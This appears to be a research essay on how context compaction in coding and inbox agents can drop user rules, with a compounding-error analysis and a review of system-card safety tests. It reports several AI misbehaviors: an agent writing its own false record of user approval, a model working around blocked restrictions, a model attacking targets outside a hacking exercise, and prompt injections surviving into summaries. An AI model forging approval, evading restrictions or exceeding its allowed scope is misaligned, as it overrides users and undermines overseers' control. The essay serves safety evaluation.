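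The closest evidence on that risk concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer. *CLORE* (2026) cites studies in which models reached correct answers through illegible reasoning. It argues that rewards that control only length barely penalize such text and may reinforce it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) links training for efficiency to condensed reasoning in models such as GPT-OSS-120B, and finds that condensing affects how well weaker models can build on the reasoning. The paper leaves open whether efficiency must reduce legibility or whether developers have just not trained for both.

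Applying this to summaries is an inference. When a model writes a summary for itself, the reward requires only that the same model can use it, so private abbreviations would not lower the score. CompactionRL's objective also had no term to keep the model's writing close to its original style. Even so, a different company's model could read and score the summaries. Cassano and Rush describe their published example as "human-readable", and it is, but they chose it, and it comes from an early version of Composer. So far, neither system shows much sign of a private shorthand.

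Selective summaries are a more immediate problem, because a summary can be clear and still omit a rule. A task reward could also favor false statements. If a summary wrongly records that the user approved a deletion, the agent finishes sooner and the reward also reinforces the summary. No experiment described here shows that training causes this, but in one of the inbox failures the agent wrote its own statement of approval.

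Developers could check for private shorthand by having a different model continue from the trained model's summaries. If performance drops much more than it does with ordinary summaries, that would suggest the text relies on something only the trained model can interpret. This test would not reveal a missing rule, because both models might finish the task without it. To find missing rules, auditors would have to check each summary against the user's original messages.

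## Which situations remain outside training and testing?

Each compaction boundary makes a training run longer and more expensive, so developers can include only a limited number. Native training therefore solves the untested-state problem only if the states after later boundaries resemble those the model saw in training.

### Why a few boundaries might be enough

After each compaction, the model works from an input of limited size, and it can't see how many compactions came before unless the harness provides the count. The input after the 25th compaction may therefore look much like the input after the third, with a different list of finished work under the same headings.

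To state this precisely, let μₖ be the distribution of states after boundary k, over many runs, and let μ₀ be the distribution of starting states. One segment of work followed by one compaction turns each state into the next. If we call this step K, then μₖ₊₁ = μₖK. The argument needs K to bring any two distributions μ and ν closer together by some factor c below 1:

d(μK, νK) ≤ c × d(μ, ν).

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Applying K repeatedly shows that, for every boundary k after boundary n,

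d(μₖ, μₙ) ≤ cⁿ.

Suppose testing stops after the third boundary, and the agent breaks a rule in 1% of the segments that follow it. With c = 0.2, c³ is 0.008, so the violation rate after any later boundary is at most 1.8%. With c = 0.5, the limit rises to 13.5%. The calculation also assumes that K stays the same throughout a run, and that the state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the agent's files and other people's actions.

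SUPO and MemAgent are consistent with this, since both worked well with many more summaries than they had in training. If MemAgent lost accuracy at a constant rate over about 700 updates, each update preserved about 99.98% of the accuracy. But both tasks were close to the ideal conditions, because the question stayed in the input, the documents didn't change, and no user added anything after the start.

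### How losses build up

Suppose a user's rule exists only in the summary, survives each boundary with probability 0.98, and is never restored once lost.

| Boundaries | Chance that the summary still has the rule | Expected number of segments worked without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.0 |
| 25 | 60% | 5.6 |
| 37 | 47% | 11.2 |

This process meets the mathematical condition, with c = 0.98, but it settles on a state in which every run has lost the rule. It does so slowly enough that little of the problem is visible in the first three boundaries. Since c³ is about 0.94, the later violation rate could be up to 94 percentage points higher than the rate measured after three boundaries.

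The condition also conflicts with what users want, because it requires differences between runs to fade, while differences caused by users' rules should last. If one user forbids deletions and another allows them, their sessions should still differ after 25 boundaries. The argument therefore works best when the harness keeps the rule outside the summary, so that only differences in the rest of the state have to fade. The condition must then hold separately for each task and each rule.

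The 98% is only an illustration. Salle and colleagues' averages for ProgramBench correspond to rule survival rates of about 69% at the first boundary and about 93% at each of the next nine. The 93% is probably too low for a typical model, because the models that lost the most rules also compacted most often.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed this kind of compounding error in imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying an expert. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert demonstrated. One error can take it into situations the expert never encountered, where it may err at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of errors can then grow in proportion to εT² rather than εT. The table shows a similar pattern. Going from 3 boundaries to 25, about 8 times as many, makes the expected time without the rule about 47 times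 as long.

This result also gives a reason for native training. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later showed that a model does better if it trains on the situations its own mistakes produce. Its performance shortfall then grows roughly as uεT, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the shortfall over the remaining steps. Reinforcement learning across boundaries gives the model this practice, because the model has to continue from its own faulty summaries.

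The improvement depends on u being small, which means the model must be able to recover from mistakes. If a summary omits a test result, the agent can run the test again, and the mistake adds one step. If it omits a rule that is recorded nowhere else, the mistake can affect the rest of the run. Then u grows with T, and the errors can again grow with the square of the run's length.

A way to recover lost rules could change the outcome considerably. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance, between one boundary and the next, of finding a lost rule in the stored transcript. About 97% of sessions would then have the rule after 3 boundaries and 96% after 25, so a test with 3 boundaries would be a good guide to much longer runs.

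### What a short summary cannot hold

Training can change what a summary includes, but not how much information a text of a given length can hold. Tirmazi and colleagues prove this by comparing compaction to a problem about one-way messages. Alice knows the full history and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question and must answer it using only the message. The shortest message that achieves a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest summary that does so. Any proven minimum length for Alice's message therefore also applies to the summaries of every compactor, trained or not.

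Suppose an agent lists the outside software packages a project uses, and compaction then replaces that list with a summary. The user later supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. The agent can answer correctly for every list the user might supply only if the summary identifies the project's packages exactly, which takes about as much space as keeping the original list.

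Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether particular addresses were on the list. They then asked about 200 addresses, half of which were on the list. In three runs, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the answers wrong, which is no better than guessing. It got 2% wrong when it had the full list in context.

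Each summary was about 1,800 characters long. At that size, a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording a set compactly, would have got about a third of the questions wrong. The theoretical minimum error rate for methods that never miss an address on the list is about 26%. The model could have written a longer summary, so the size limit doesn't fully explain its failure. It wrote in the summaries that it couldn't store the list, and described the kinds of address instead.

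Few agents have to remember 15,000 addresses, and one that did could save them to a file. A short rule such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" fits easily into any summary. Models drop such rules because they give them low priority, which training could in principle correct. The limit on a summary's length matters more when a rule depends on a long record, as when a user asks an agent to delete only the emails the user has approved one by one.

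Each additional compaction can only lose more information unless the agent retrieves some from outside, so a single compaction is the best case. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open how quickly errors grow with repeated compaction. They note that OpenAI's Codex already warns users that long threads with several compactions can make the model less accurate.

The amount of work a summary must cover grows with each compaction. In the coding example at the start, each segment added about 170,000 tokens, so a 3,000-token summary would cover about 510,000 tokens of work after 3 boundaries and 4.25 million after 25. The project has also changed throughout, and other people may have edited it. Two summaries can therefore look alike even when the situations they describe are very different. For example, both may include the line "All tests pass," which could be accurate after the third boundary but long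 out of date by the 25th.

### How often real sessions compact

SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* reports figures on real use from 8,058 publicly shared sessions with Claude and Codex. TraceLab infers a compaction when the input shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens from near the session's peak and then recovers only slowly.

| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
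| Sessions | 5,319 | 2,739 |
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.4% | 17.4% |
| Average compactions in those sessions | 2.28 | 4.16 |
| 90th percentile in those sessions | 5 | 7 |
| 99th percentile in those sessions | 12 | 37 |
| Compactions at a step the user started | 33.0% | 17.5% |

Most sessions never compact, and those that do average 3.5 compactions, close to the limit of three that both Jiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used in training. The longest sessions are the concern. About one Codex session in 575 reaches 37 compactions, and by then a rule with a 98% chance of surviving each compaction is more likely to be missing than present.

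These counts leave out some compactions, since a harness that compacts at 40,000 tokens can't produce a drop of 64,000. People who share their sessions may not be typical users. The difference between Claude and Codex doesn't show that one handles long work better, because their users, tasks and context windows may differ.

### Where use differs from training

Use and training differ most obviously in the number of boundaries, since the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at Salle and colleagues' lowest trigger. In the earlier experiments, changing the harness, the summary prompt or the trigger also changed the results. The most direct evidence on native training comes from the larger CompactionRL model, whose coding score fell only modestly when its trigger was much lower.

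The coding problems used to train CompactionRL give the agent a task at the start and then leave it to work, so they offer no practice at keeping track of instructions that a user changes along the way. In TraceLab's data, about one compaction in five happened at a step the user started, either with a command to compact or with a new request. The model may then have a summary of old instructions and a new message that changes some of them. If a user first forbids all deletions, later allows the agent to delete promotional emails, and then withdraws that permission, the summary has to record which instruction is current.

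In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. It says Astra handles such messages better, but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the improvement holds after compaction.

**Hostile content.** In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max against several such attacks, including instructions to take a particular action in a later step, but doesn't say whether any test crossed a compaction boundary. An instruction to act later could become more dangerous if a summary repeats it, because the model would no longer see its source and might mistake it for part of the task. *Governance Decay* found that hostile text can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

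The proof by Tirmazi and colleagues doesn't cover an attacker who can see the summary before choosing what to ask. Agents may need more space to withstand such an attacker, but how much more is an open question.

**Unfamiliar tasks.** Tirmazi and colleagues also point out that a compactor designed for a known mix of questions can have a low average error and still do badly on a rare case. A natively trained model has this problem because it learns which details its training tasks usually require. A model trained on software repairs may learn to keep file paths and test results, then omit a client's confidentiality request when it works through a set of contracts. Li and colleagues tested only coding and command-line work, so their results don't address this problem.

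### Compaction settings in a testing tool

Safety testers already have the means to run agents across compaction boundaries. In Inspect, the testing software from UK AISI, they can choose from five settings:

| Setting | What it does | The test's opening messages |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | Uses the model provider's compaction if there is one, otherwise a summary | Depends on which it uses |
| Native | Uses the provider's own compaction, for OpenAI models and Claude 4.6 | Depends on the provider |
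| Summary | Has a model replace the conversation with a summary | Kept |
| Edit | Clears old reasoning, then all but the last three tool results | Kept |
| Trim | Drops part of the conversation, keeping 80% of messages by default | Kept |

UK AISI recommends Auto for most purposes, but Native most closely matches a product that uses the provider's compaction. Native also lets testers evaluate a model's trained behavior together with the compaction service its developer built.

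Whether a test reveals lost rules can depend on the compaction setting. Inspect's Summary setting keeps a rule in the opening messages word for word. In OpenCode, that rule would survive only if the summary included it, so a model could pass the test in Inspect and still lose the rule in OpenCode. Inspect also summarizes only what came after the previous summary, whereas many harnesses summarize the old summary again. To test whether a rule survives summarization in Inspect, testers would have to introduce it after the task has started.

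A test may never reach a compaction boundary, even with compaction turned on. With Inspect's default trigger and a million-token window, most tests would end long before the first compaction. Testers can set a much lower trigger to force several boundaries, but the model may then compact at points where it never would in real use. Inspect keeps the full message history, so testers can check afterwards which rules were missing from a readable summary.

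### What the system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. The card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually informative about some of its test settings:

| Test | Tester | Use of compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | OpenAI | Up to 10 context windows per run |
| Hacking ability | Irregular, a security company | Not fully used |
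| Ability to work autonomously | METR, a research organization | Possibly not fully used |
| Deception and sabotage | Apollo Research, a safety organization | Repeated with compaction for tasks where a run had passed 100,000 tokens |
| Refusing to write malware, prompt injection, destructive actions | OpenAI | Not stated |

OpenAI allowed 10 context windows in the hacking tests so that it wouldn't underestimate the model. It found large improvements over earlier models and attributes much of the gain to the model's ability to continue past a full window. Irregular, which had little time to experiment with compaction, found the model about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less capable. OpenAI and Irregular used different challenges, so compaction may explain only part of the difference between their results. METR also tried compaction but didn't find that the model performed significantly better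 than with METR's usual set-up.

Apollo's tests come closest to showing how the model's conduct changes across a compaction boundary. With compaction, performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings. Apollo also found that the software around the model didn't significantly affect how often the model deceived. That is mildly reassuring, although OpenAI doesn't give separate deception rates with and without compaction.

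OpenAI was most explicit about compaction in tests of what the model can do. This makes sense for hacking, where a test without compaction could miss a dangerous ability, but such a test could also miss failures of conduct. For example, the test for destructive actions measures whether the model preserves changes that a user has made. OpenAI doesn't state whether this test used compaction, so we can't tell whether the model would still preserve those changes when it knew about them only from a summary.

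Anthropic (2026) describes a wide range of tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including tests of agentic safety, reward hacking and the ability to sabotage work. In its launch post, Anthropic reports low rates of misaligned behavior and presents compaction as a way for the model to work on longer tasks. Those rates are direct evidence about compacted sessions only to the extent that the tests included such sessions.

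OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, has a much longer section on alignment, but OpenAI doesn't mention compaction there. Two of the tests start each run just after the agent has met a restriction, such as a blocked command or a denied request for access. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra never tried to get around the blocked command, and it worked around the other restrictions in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both tests, the restriction is among the most recent things in the model's input, which makes it much easier to follow than a rule the user gave several compaction boundaries earlier.

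In the largest test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, keeping the earlier conversation fixed and having Astra write only the final turn. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the conversations may have contained compacted histories, since they came from real work. But earlier models would have written those summaries, so the test would measure how Astra works from other models' summaries, not whether its own summaries keep the user's rules. Astra wrote only one turn per task, so the test also couldn't detect losses that build up over a long run.

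Another result in the card shows how much an explicit rule can affect a current model's behavior. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). If a summary left out that restriction, the agent's instructions would be more like the first set. UK AISI didn't test such an omission. Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, so its behavior in real use could differ.

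Changes to a product can also make earlier test results less relevant. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said its new system of notes and searchable earlier windows would become the default for Astra in Codex within weeks. Tests with ordinary summaries would then no longer cover the default setup, and testers would have to run them again with the notes and search tools.
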